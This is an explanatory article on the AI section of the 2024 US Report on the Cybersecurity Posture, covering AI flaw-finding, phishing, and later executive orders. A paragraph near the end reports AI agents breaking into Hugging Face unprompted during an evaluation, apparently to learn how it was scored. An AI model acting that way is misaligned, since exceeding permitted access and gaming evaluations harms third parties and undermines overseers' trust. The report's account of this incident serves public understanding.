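# AI in the 2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States, issued under Harry Coker Jr.

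## What is the posture report, and where does AI stand in it?

The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* surveys how well the country can defend its computer systems, and is the first report of its kind from the federal government. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published it on May 7, 2024, and its director, Harry Coker Jr., signed the opening letter. Artificial intelligence (AI) takes up about one page, as the last of five trends that ONCD judged to have changed cybersecurity during 2023.

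### The office, its director and the law

ONCD is part of the Executive Office of the President. It advises the president on cybersecurity and tries to get the many agencies with cyber duties to work from one plan. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, traces the office to the first Trump administration's decision in 2018 to abolish the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator. Two years later, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a federal panel on cyber defense, urged Congress to write a replacement into law. Congress did so in January 2021, but it gave the new director many duties and little power to compel anyone. Frazier quotes an early assessment that the post carried "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president." Much of the progress ONCD reports is therefore the work of other agencies.

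Coker was new to the job. The first director, Chris Inglis, resigned in February 2023, and two acting directors followed. On December 12, 2023, the Senate confirmed Coker, a former executive director of the National Security Agency who had spent much of his career at the CIA. He was the fourth chief in less than a year for a staff of around 90, according to The Record's *Cyber director sees potential for a new era in White House office* (2024). He stayed until January 2025.

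The report covers calendar year 2023, with some attention to the first months of 2024. Coker was confirmed less than three weeks before the end of 2023, so most of the year under review came before his tenure. MeriTalk (2024), a news outlet on government technology, noted that Kemba Walden, one of the two acting directors before him, had announced the report in September 2023. Coker previewed it in February 2024 and released it in May.

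The report exists because a statute requires it. The text of 6 U.S.C. § 1500, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2024 Edition* (2024), gives the director two separate annual duties:

- a report to the president, the national security adviser and Congress on the state of the nation's cybersecurity posture, on how effective national cyber policy and strategy are, and on how far agencies have carried them out;
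- a report to Congress on cybersecurity threats and issues, "including any new or emerging technologies" that may affect national security, economic prosperity or the enforcement of the law.

ONCD met both duties with one document. The document covers AI mainly because of the duty on emerging technologies, since the other duty does not require the director to discuss any particular technology.

Congress also defined "cybersecurity posture" as the ability to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from an intrusion that could have significant consequences. Examples of such consequences are serious disruption of a federal system, loss of service in critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals and the like) and a large theft of money or trade secrets. Posture is therefore a capacity, not a count of the attacks in a given year or of the government's responses to them. This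 distinction matters for the report's main finding.

Both duties are annual and date from the creation of the office, yet this first edition appeared more than three years later.

### Five trends, with AI last

After Coker's letter and a summary, the report has an introduction and three main parts: an account of the "strategic environment," a long list of federal efforts in twelve areas, and a short outlook. The trends appear in the account of the strategic environment, after a set of problems the office calls enduring, such as insecure programming habits, old internet protocols and a shortage of trained staff.

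The report's first trend is the risk to critical infrastructure. The Office of the National Cyber Director uses Volt Typhoon, analysts' name for a hacking group working for China, as its main example. In 2023 the group gained access to infrastructure in the United States and the Indo-Pacific region. The choice of targets alarmed the office because they held little of interest to a spy, but control over them could let China disrupt physical systems and hamper American and allied forces in a crisis.

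In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. According to the office, American victims' reports of these attacks to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by 22% in 2023, after a dip the year before, and the cost of the incidents rose by 74%. The office cautioned that complete data are hard to get because many victims don't report attacks.

The supply chain passage describes attacks that reach many victims through one supplier, with three examples from 2023. Intruders at a widely used identity management firm stole credentials and session tokens (the digital passes that keep a user logged in) that could give access to thousands of its customers. Other attackers compromised a popular business communications product. In December, Russia's foreign intelligence service targeted servers that programmers use to compile and test software, presumably to tamper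 with the code.

Commercial spyware is software that private vendors sell to governments for secretly reading and controlling someone's phone or computer. According to the office, buyers have used it against journalists, activists, human rights defenders and government officials, and some foreign governments and persons have used it against US government personnel.

AI is the last of the five numbered trends, though ONCD does not say that the order is a ranking. It gets four paragraphs, twice as many as each of the other trends. They describe what AI tools might do for defenders and what criminals and authoritarian governments might do with them, but they contain no statistics on attacks or losses and name no incident, attacker or victim. The spyware passage also lacks figures and named cases, but there ONCD at least asserts that spyware has been used against American officials.

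Elsewhere, the report mentions AI only briefly. The introduction lists it with quantum information science and microelectronics as a field that is transforming computing. The report groups federal efforts into twelve areas, and the ninth includes President Biden's executive order on AI along with clean energy and the technical foundations of the internet. Coker does not mention AI in his opening letter. The hard challenges he identifies there are overlapping cybersecurity regulations, the strength of the agencies that oversee each infrastructure sector, and small organizations facing capable adversaries.

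The office treats quantum computing, another emerging technology, differently from AI. It lists quantum computing among the enduring challenges, even though a large-scale quantum computer did not yet exist. The office explains that experts have known "for decades" that such a machine could break many of the widely used codes that protect health records, personal finances and most internet payments. It could therefore identify one clear mechanism for the quantum danger, though not a date, whereas it could not yet point to a defining harm from AI, which was already in wide use. The summary of the report's outlook for 2024 and beyond calls for continued investment in quantum information science but does not mention AI.

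### What "improved" rests on

The report's main finding is that the national cybersecurity posture "improved" over the past year. The White House (2024) put the same sentence near the top of its fact sheet. ONCD attributes the improvement to steady progress on the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the Biden administration issued in March 2023, and measures that progress by counting completed tasks. The first version of the strategy's implementation plan, from July 2023, gave federal agencies 69 tasks. Of the 36 due by the second quarter of 2024, agencies finished 33 (92%) on time.

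Agencies had completed 33 of the 69 initiatives in the first plan, a little under half, and the office described another 33 as on track for later deadlines. The 92 percent figure counts only the initiatives that were already due, but The Record reported it as the share of the whole plan. MeriTalk identified the three late tasks: a plan for securing the unclassified systems of civilian agencies, an FBI effort to disrupt hackers faster and on a larger scale, and a proposed rule to bring the requirements of an earlier cybersecurity order into federal purchasing.

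A bigger difficulty is that many of the tasks count as finished once an agency produces a document. The Defense Department had to publish an updated cyber strategy, the Justice Department had to propose legislation against cybercrime, and ONCD had to "explore approaches" to making software companies liable for insecure products. Such work may well be worth doing, but an agency can complete it without making any hospital or water utility harder to break into. One task that ONCD counts as done on time required the FBI to increase the speed and scale of its operations against ransomware, but the same report shows ransomware complaints up by 22% and their cost up by 74%.

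The finding could still be right despite those figures, because posture is the ability to withstand attacks, and a country's defenses can improve while attacks increase. Victims may also have become more willing to report attacks. But this was the report's first edition, with no earlier measurement for comparison, so readers can check the claim that posture "improved" only through the task count.

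The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had already raised this problem. In June 2023, it warned that the strategy still needed specific objectives and performance measures (GAO 2023). GAO's fuller review, *Cybersecurity* (2024), appeared in February 2024, three months before the posture report. It compared the strategy and the implementation plan with six features that GAO looks for in any national strategy, and found four in full and two only in part. The gaps were cost estimates and outcome measures, which would show whether the tasks were making anything more secure.

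ONCD staff told the auditors that the percentage of tasks finished on time would be the overall measure of performance. They agreed that outcome measures would be valuable but said the cybersecurity field in general had no meaningful ones. GAO disagreed and offered examples. ONCD could count the warnings that agencies produce from incident reports and ask recipients whether the warnings helped. It could also track how many campaigns against hackers the government runs and how quickly. The Treasury Department already collected data on the number and value of ransomware incidents, which totaled about $886 million for 2021.

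In its written reply, ONCD agreed to look for tasks that suited outcome measures, but it contested the examples. It said these measured output, which can be "a proxy (though not a substitute)" for outcomes. Developing real outcome measures remained an open research problem. Sara Friedman (2024) reported in *ONCD provides update on implementation plan efforts for national cyber strategy* that the office told the press it was "aggressively and effectively implementing" the strategy.

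ONCD was partly right in this exchange. Counts of warnings or disruption campaigns measure government activity, and the 92% figure has the same weakness. Ransomware losses are an imperfect measure, but they do show what happens to victims. Three months later, ONCD published a figure of that kind in the posture report, but used it to describe the threat rather than to test the strategy.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, carried an assessment that read the report differently than the auditors might have, calling it a milestone toward a more "empirical and data-driven" view of the country's readiness. That is reasonable compared with having no national report at all. Outside assessors also rely on task counts, and can reach a gloomier conclusion. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Jiwon Ma (2025) counted how many of the Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations the government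 had carried out, and judged that the nation's ability to protect itself from cyber threats was stalling and in several areas slipping.

The dispute over measures outlasted Coker's term. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter dated September 2, 2025 to the new director, Sean Cairncross, still listed the recommendation on outcomes as open. ONCD officials had told GAO in August that they were developing measures and planned to include them in the 2026 update of the implementation plan. The status page for GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) records the same plan and lists the recommendation as open, but has no entry later than August 2025. In March 2026 the White House issued a new cyber strategy. Cairncross had said that an action plan would accompany it, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted five days later that none appeared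 to have come out with it.

### Whether there was a second edition

No later posture report appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The new administration would have been responsible for an edition covering calendar year 2024, and ONCD had no confirmed director between Coker's departure in January 2025 and Cairncross's confirmation that August. Soon after the March 2026 strategy came out, Matthew Ferren wrote in *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* that the administration did not appear to have met the director's duty to report to Congress every year on cyber threats. On December 1, 2026, the White House's ONCD news page listed only two items, the new strategy and Cairncross's confirmation.

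That evidence is not proof, because the statute requires the director to report to the president and Congress but does not require publication. Officials could have sent a report that the public has not seen. The four paragraphs about the AI of 2023 are still the only ones on AI in any publicly known posture report. David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross in November 2026, so the duty to write the next edition has again passed to a new director.

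## What does the report say AI will do for defenders and attackers?

The report recalls the chatbots and image generators of 2023 and predicts that AI will "almost certainly" keep developing fast. The Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that most of the help for defenders "could eventually" or "may" arrive, but that attackers can produce cheap, persuasive fakes "today."

### Watching networks with too few people

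The report notes that defenders have long used machine learning to filter email and recognize malicious software. It says newer tools "could eventually" help people notice unusual network traffic, coordinate the defense of complex systems and support a workforce "already stretched thin."

Detection software learns how a network normally behaves (which machines exchange data, when and how much) and flags departures from that pattern. If a hospital's billing server starts sending large files abroad at night, for example, that should be investigated. But most unusual traffic is harmless, and a detector that flags all of it will hide the few real intrusions among false alarms. A newer AI tool could check the alert against login records and maintenance schedules to assess whether the cause is harmless or an intrusion.

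AI could also help defenders coordinate. An intruder may leave one trace on a laptop and another in a cloud account, with different teams watching each. A tool that monitors both could connect the traces and disconnect the affected machines. If it also sorts the routine alerts, a small staff has more time for the serious ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said much the same in January 2024 in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It expected AI to improve the detection and sorting of attacks, but called for more work on how far this would limit the threat. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because a company that stops an intruder early seldom announces it. ONCD's predictions about code are easier to test because software flaws leave a public record.

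### Useful code and secure code

ONCD wrote that large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, "cannot yet generate commercially useful secure code without human intervention." Code is useful if it does what the customer wants, which anyone can check by running it. Secure code must also withstand input that its author never imagined, and a demonstration won't show whether it does. For example, a web page can show every honest customer the right bill and still show a stranger's bill to anyone who changes the account number in the address bar.

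The sentence is now out of date on usefulness, since AI models write a large share of commercial software. But people usually direct that work, and reviewers and automated tests check the code before it reaches customers, so it is weak evidence of what models can do both securely and alone. A competition that ended fifteen months after the posture report comes closer to testing this.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

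DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built what *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the competition, calls cyber reasoning systems. These use LLMs to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The organizers planted flaws in programs written in C and Java, so they knew which flaws the systems should find.

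According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, a system earned points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, and the scoring also rewarded speed and accuracy. The rules forbade human interaction. Since a patch is itself code, a correct one met all of ONCD's conditions, though only for a repair rather than a whole product.

DARPA (2024) published the semifinal results in August 2024, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave those of the final a year later:

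| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

A patch in the final took 45 minutes on average. The finalists together spent about $359,000 on computing and AI models, or roughly $152 per successful task. DARPA named Team Atlanta the winner in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and said the competitors had shown that autonomous systems could secure the software underlying critical infrastructure.

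The results are good, but they pool the work of seven finalists, so any one system may have done much worse. They also don't reflect language models alone, because the teams combined LLMs with older techniques that examine code or watch it run, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop reported that the systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C.

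By August 2025, ONCD's "cannot yet" claim was no longer true of many small repairs. But the finalists were not asked to write a new product securely, and they left 27 of the 70 planted flaws unpatched.

ONCD also predicted that AI "may" help developers identify flaws in new code and suggest fixes. This proved too cautious, since AI has also found many flaws in code already in use. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that LLMs found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

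### Many more flaws found than fixed

The effect shows in the public catalog of software flaws, whose entries are called CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing," though this is his expert estimate, not a count.

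The number of flaws in Microsoft's monthly releases rose even more steeply. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) puts the average before June at about 100 a month. The September release had 975 and the October release had 1,415.

Most of these flaws probably existed already, so a higher count does not mean that software got worse, and defenders can only fix flaws that somebody has found. VulnCheck also reports that the share attackers exploit has held at about 1.4%. At that rate, the doubled total means about 1,400 exploited flaws on the 2026 count, against some 670 for 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argued that security teams should set priorities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the likely damage to the business, rather than by severity scores alone.

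Software flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that between September 8 and November 2, the ledger's total findings grew by 11,813 to 37,966, but the number marked fixed grew by only 15, to 217.

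Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings exaggerates the gap, because most of those findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them. The better comparison is with the 5,087 findings that the ledger marked as disclosed to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of those, although VulnCheck suspects that a bug inflates the 5,087 figure.

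The ledger may also lag behind events. VulnCheck traced 442 catalog entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Glasswing's partners also repair their own products, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, noted that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer figure of 629 confirmed patches for the 5,087 flaws, which is still only about 12%.

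People are the bottleneck in checking and fixing flaws. In October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a free scanner for projects that opt in, which VulnCheck criticized for passing the checking on to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. ONCD describes a tool that suggests fixes to a developer, but doesn't mention that someone still has to decide whether the flaw is real, make sure the repair breaks nothing else and release an update, which users must then install.

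### Rewriting old code

Some of that work would be unnecessary if ONCD's most ambitious prediction came true. ONCD wrote that AI tools, as they mature, "could be able to" rewrite existing software in memory-safe languages.

In C, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. A program that reserves space for 100 characters and then accepts 200 may overwrite the adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Translating C code into such a language therefore removes most of these flaws at once, including those that nobody has found.

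Translating C into Rust is also harder than patching it. C code does not specify which part of a program is responsible for a piece of memory or for how long, so the translator has to work that out. A literal translation can keep the original's memory-safety risks, because Rust lets programmers switch off its checks in marked sections. The new version must also keep the old one's quirks if other software depends on them. An AI tool can propose a translation, run both versions on the same inputs and revise until the results match, but the two versions may still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover.

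In 2024, DARPA began TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a research program on this problem. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offers only indirect evidence, because a system can repair one flaw without understanding the whole program. ONCD's use of "could" was reasonable.

### Cheap persuasion, surveillance and personal data

ONCD wrote that LLMs could already generate "persuasive and micro-targeted" text, images, audio and video in different languages, quickly and cheaply. It said criminals, hacktivists and others with little money or skill may use this for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and for information operations, which try to sway public opinion.

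LLMs reduce the work of tailoring messages to individual targets. A phisher used to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and writing a careful message to one. With an LLM, a phisher can enter public details about thousands of targets and get a message for each, in the right language and about the right employer. People running information operations can use the same method to write posts for many fake accounts without repetition.

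The NCSC had reached a view similar to ONCD's, which emphasized people with limited resources. It noted that AI could already write lures without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. It rated the expected gains for three levels of attacker across five kinds of task, and the largest, "significant uplift," was for the least skilled attackers in phishing and similar deception.

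ONCD stated without qualification that AI technologies enable authoritarian governments to target journalists, dissidents and human rights defenders more effectively and efficiently. Older censorship software looks for banned words, which people evade with nicknames and allusions, but a language model can recognize the meaning. Face recognition lets a few officials search footage from thousands of cameras.

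The report is more cautious about privacy, saying that "without safeguards," AI "may" make it easier to extract, identify and exploit personal data. Software can identify a person by combining details that are harmless on their own, such as an old address, a photo and a record from a leaked database. The NCSC was more confident about a related danger, judging that attackers would "almost certainly" use AI to analyze stolen data faster, which would make their attacks more damaging.

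### What the passage leaves out

ONCD presented AI's ability to find flaws only as a way to help developers, but attackers can use it too. The passage does not mention attackers using AI to find or exploit flaws, unless the phrase "other malicious cyber activity" covers it.

By 2026 this had become a practical concern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly flaws were discovered and exploited. In *Google*, a news report on that study, Greig (2026) wrote that the group had counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. The group attributed the increase to the rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in previously unknown ones. When a vendor releases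 a fix, an attacker can use an LLM to compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update.

Defenders still seem to have gained more from AI so far, according to a VulnCheck researcher whose view Poireault (2026) reported in July in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But when one AI system finds a flaw, another can find it too. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. It did so because AI makes it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw, Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

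ONCD could have included the danger of AI-assisted exploitation in May 2024, because Britain's NCSC had done so in January. The NCSC judged that AI was likely to help with developing malware, finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. It also warned that AI would probably make it harder to install updates before attackers struck. However, it expected any near-term gain to go mostly to attackers who were already capable, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. A short review of 2023 could reasonably put phishing first, but a sentence on exploitation would have made it more balanced.

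This part of the report also leaves out attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data a model learns from, stealing the model, or hiding instructions in a document so that an AI assistant follows them. ONCD's closing call for safeguards "against misuse" refers to harmful uses of AI, not attacks on it. Later in the report, ONCD does touch on the subject when it says that some developers will have to tell the government how well they can defend against sophisticated attackers.

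The NCSC's January assessment explicitly excluded this subject, but ONCD had other material to draw on. In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency, had jointly published guidelines on building AI systems securely. The risk has grown as AI has spread. In a later assessment that looks ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI in critical infrastructure "almost certainly" gives attackers more targets.

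The passage also assumes that a person or a government is behind every attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, without being told to. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the evaluation was scored. ONCD can't fairly be faulted for missing this possibility in a review of 2023, and the NCSC did not discuss it either. The NCSC assumed in its forecast that there would be no significant breakthrough toward transformative AI within two years, and it advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

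## What was the government doing about AI, and what became of it?

Most of the AI measures in the posture report came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, about eight months after the report appeared. The revocation ended the duties that rested on the order alone, but agencies could continue work they were doing under other authority. By mid-2026, the Trump administration had returned to several of the same problems.

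The order covered much more than cybersecurity. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by saying that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril." *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists hiring, agencies' own use of generative AI and international leadership among the order's subjects. The Office of the National Cyber Director highlighted three measures that bear on cybersecurity, and elsewhere in its report mentioned a proposed rule for cloud companies and some work on privacy.

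The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. Three days after revoking it, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

### Tools that find and fix flaws

The first measure was a program to develop AI tools that find and repair vulnerabilities in critical software. It addressed a labor shortage, since there is far more old code than skilled people can inspect, and an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

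Biden's order told the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to run pilot projects on the government's own software and networks. CISA, part of DHS, reported on its pilot in July 2024 and concluded that AI tools were best used to supplement existing scanners rather than replace them.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had the same aim for open-source software. DARPA announced the competition in August 2023, before Biden signed the order, and the competition had its own budget and managers, so revoking the order did not stop it. The final took place in August 2025, under Trump. Of the three measures, this kind of work was least affected by the change of president, mainly because little of it depended on the order.

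### The board and the guidelines

The second measure concerned critical infrastructure. The staff of a water utility, for example, may not know how an AI model can fail, and the model's developers have probably never run a utility. Biden told DHS to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to bring infrastructure operators and AI developers together. He also told DHS to write guidelines for operators, based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

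NIST's framework, released in January 2023, is a voluntary method for managing AI risks. An organization first decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), then works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong ("map"), tests how likely and how bad that would be ("measure"), and acts on the worst risks ("manage").

DHS had set up the board and issued the guidelines by the end of April 2024, a week before the report came out, but ONCD still described both as work DHS had been ordered to do. The board had 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia. The guidelines covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and design failures, one of which ONCD left out of its own passage on AI.

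In November 2024 the department published a framework, also voluntary and written with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud companies, developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. Two months later, the new leadership of DHS ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, leaving the board without members. The department does not appear to have revived it. The guidelines still exist as documents, and so does NIST's framework, which never depended on Biden's order. But the board was the only standing body in which AI developers and infrastructure operators were supposed to keep the advice up to date.

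### The duty to report defenses

Of the three measures, only the third put an obligation on AI companies. It would require developers of certain models to tell the Commerce Department how well they could defend themselves against sophisticated attackers.

The worry was that AI models could be stolen. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and can remove the developer's safeguards. A foreign intelligence service might therefore get a frontier model much more cheaply by stealing one than by building one.

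Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Until Commerce set a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers of such models had to report how they protected the training process and the weights, and how their models did in safety tests. The reporting requirement did not itself require good defenses, but having to describe their security to the government gave companies some reason to improve it.

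In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, and it appears never to have issued a final version. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. Developers file these reports after an incident, whereas Biden's order would have required them to tell the government about weak defenses beforehand.

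### The cloud rule

Hackers often rent servers in the United States. Their traffic then looks domestic, and they can abandon a server before investigators get a court order for its records. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make it harder for foreigners to use American cloud services this way. The rule covered "infrastructure as a service," which is the rental of raw computing power and storage.

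The providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell Commerce when one of those customers trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. An attacker could have gotten around this by renting servers in another country, or by using an American front company that the provider didn't detect. Still, the rule would have made hiding harder and given the government some information about who was training powerful models on American machines.

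The proposal's identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 on the last full day of his first term, and its reports on AI training came from Biden's order. The revocation of Biden's order in 2025 removed the legal basis for the reports, but Commerce could still have finished the rule on identity checks. It does not appear to have issued a final rule on either.

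The White House had nevertheless already counted this task as complete, because the implementation plan for the National Cybersecurity Strategy called only for Commerce to "publish a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking," which it had done. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) lists no other task under the goal of preventing abuse of American infrastructure, though it commits CISA to issuing a final rule on reporting cyber incidents. The cloud rule has probably never stopped an attacker, but it is one of the 33 tasks behind the 92% completion figure.

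### Privacy guidance

Biden's order also told agencies to protect Americans' privacy as they developed and used AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director cited two steps. In December 2023, NIST issued draft guidance on a technique called differential privacy, and in February 2024, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation set up a research network on privacy technology.

Even a table of statistics can leak facts about individuals. If a hospital publishes the number of patients with a rare disease before and after one person is admitted, anyone who knows the admission date can work out that person's diagnosis. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that if two databases differ in one person's record, the probability of getting any given result from one is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. When ε is close to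 zero, the result reveals almost nothing about whether that person is in the data, but the statistics are less accurate.

NIST wrote guidance to help agencies judge vendors' claims of differential privacy, which can be true even when ε is so large that it protects nobody. NIST published the final version in March 2025, after the revocation, which again suggests that technical work inside an established agency was fairly safe.

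### No place for AI in the plans

None of these measures had much of a footing in the strategy that ONCD was responsible for. The posture report closes with six efforts that needed "a specific focus in the coming year," each with money in the president's budget request:

- stronger agencies to oversee each infrastructure sector;
- the cyber workforce;
- the reporting of incidents by infrastructure companies;
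- a new Justice Department section on national security cyber cases;
- a CISA system for combining and analyzing security data;
- the move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

AI is not among them. The CISA system is meant to automate data analysis, so it might well use machine learning, but ONCD does not say so. AI is also missing from the titles of the 36 tasks in the report's progress table. The table includes the cloud rule, but under a title that mentions only infrastructure providers and resellers.

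None of the 100 tasks in version 2 of the implementation plan mentions AI, though the plan came out with the report and would have been the natural place to add work on it. The 31 new tasks include help for water utilities, guidance on making semiconductors securely and a program to steer teenagers away from hacking. The closest to AI is a task on digital identity, under which NIST might evaluate facial recognition.

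The plan's lack of AI tasks has a reasonable explanation. The plan carries out a strategy from March 2023, when ChatGPT was about three months old, and Biden had given AI its own order with its own deadlines. Listing the same work twice would have added paperwork. But the arrangement meant that federal AI security policy depended on one document that the next president could revoke. A cybersecurity plan with AI tasks could also have been dropped, but it would at least have given ONCD a reason to keep track of them.

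### Two cybersecurity orders in 2025

On January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden tried to make AI part of cybersecurity policy itself by signing Executive Order 14144. According to the White House's *New Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), the order started a partnership with industry to use AI to defend the energy sector. It also directed research on AI tools for finding flaws, detecting threats and managing patches, and on ways for agencies to report flaws and incidents in AI systems.

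Trump revoked the other order but amended this one in June 2025, through Executive Order 14306. The original order and the amending one both describe China as the "most active and persistent" cyber threat (Federal Register, 2025; Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Trump deleted the section on digital identity and shortened the one on AI, cutting the energy partnership, a Pentagon program to use advanced models for cyber defense, and most of the research agenda. Two tasks remained, both due by November 1, 2025. Agencies had to give academic researchers access to existing data on cyber defense, and the defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies had to handle flaws in AI software through their normal processes for managing vulnerabilities.

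The second of these is more useful than it sounds, because flaws that nobody tracks don't get fixed. But it was uncertain whether anyone would do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* pointed out that NIST, which had many of the tasks in the amended order, faced a proposed budget cut of 22%, and that CISA faced substantial cuts while its responsibilities grew.

### The return of AI security in 2026

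In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which called for a center where infrastructure companies could share information about AI-related threats. A new national cyber strategy followed in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* finds that the two documents treat AI as a national security capability, an economic asset, a critical infrastructure issue and a field of competition with other countries. AI therefore has a place in the current strategy that it lacked in the 2024 task lists, but no action plan for that strategy has been published, so it does not commit any agency to a date.

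Trump made the commitments in an executive order of June 2, 2026, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that take part voluntarily. The order also provides for wider access to defensive tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate, for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities (Federal Register, 2026). This goes further than the energy partnership Trump had cut a year earlier.

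Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* describes the clearinghouse's job as coordinating the search for software flaws, confirming the ones people find, and prioritizing repairs and the distribution of patches. This is the right problem to address, because AI systems now find flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them, and ten companies scanning the same program may send its one volunteer maintainer ten reports of the same bug. However, a clearinghouse can only prioritize repairs, and someone still has to make them.

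The order also creates a process for the government to see frontier models early. The duty Biden placed on developers had depended at first on how much computing they used, but the new category of "covered frontier models" depends on what a model can do in cyber operations. Capability is a better test of danger because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, though measuring it requires good evaluations. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* stresses that developers remain free to release their models, and concludes that the order in effect reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

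The earlier concern about theft also resurfaced under Trump. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that Trump had issued a directive ordering agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers against foreign adversaries. Biden had wanted companies to report on their defenses, while Trump made the agencies responsible for protection and asked them to work more closely with the companies.

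### "Buying time"

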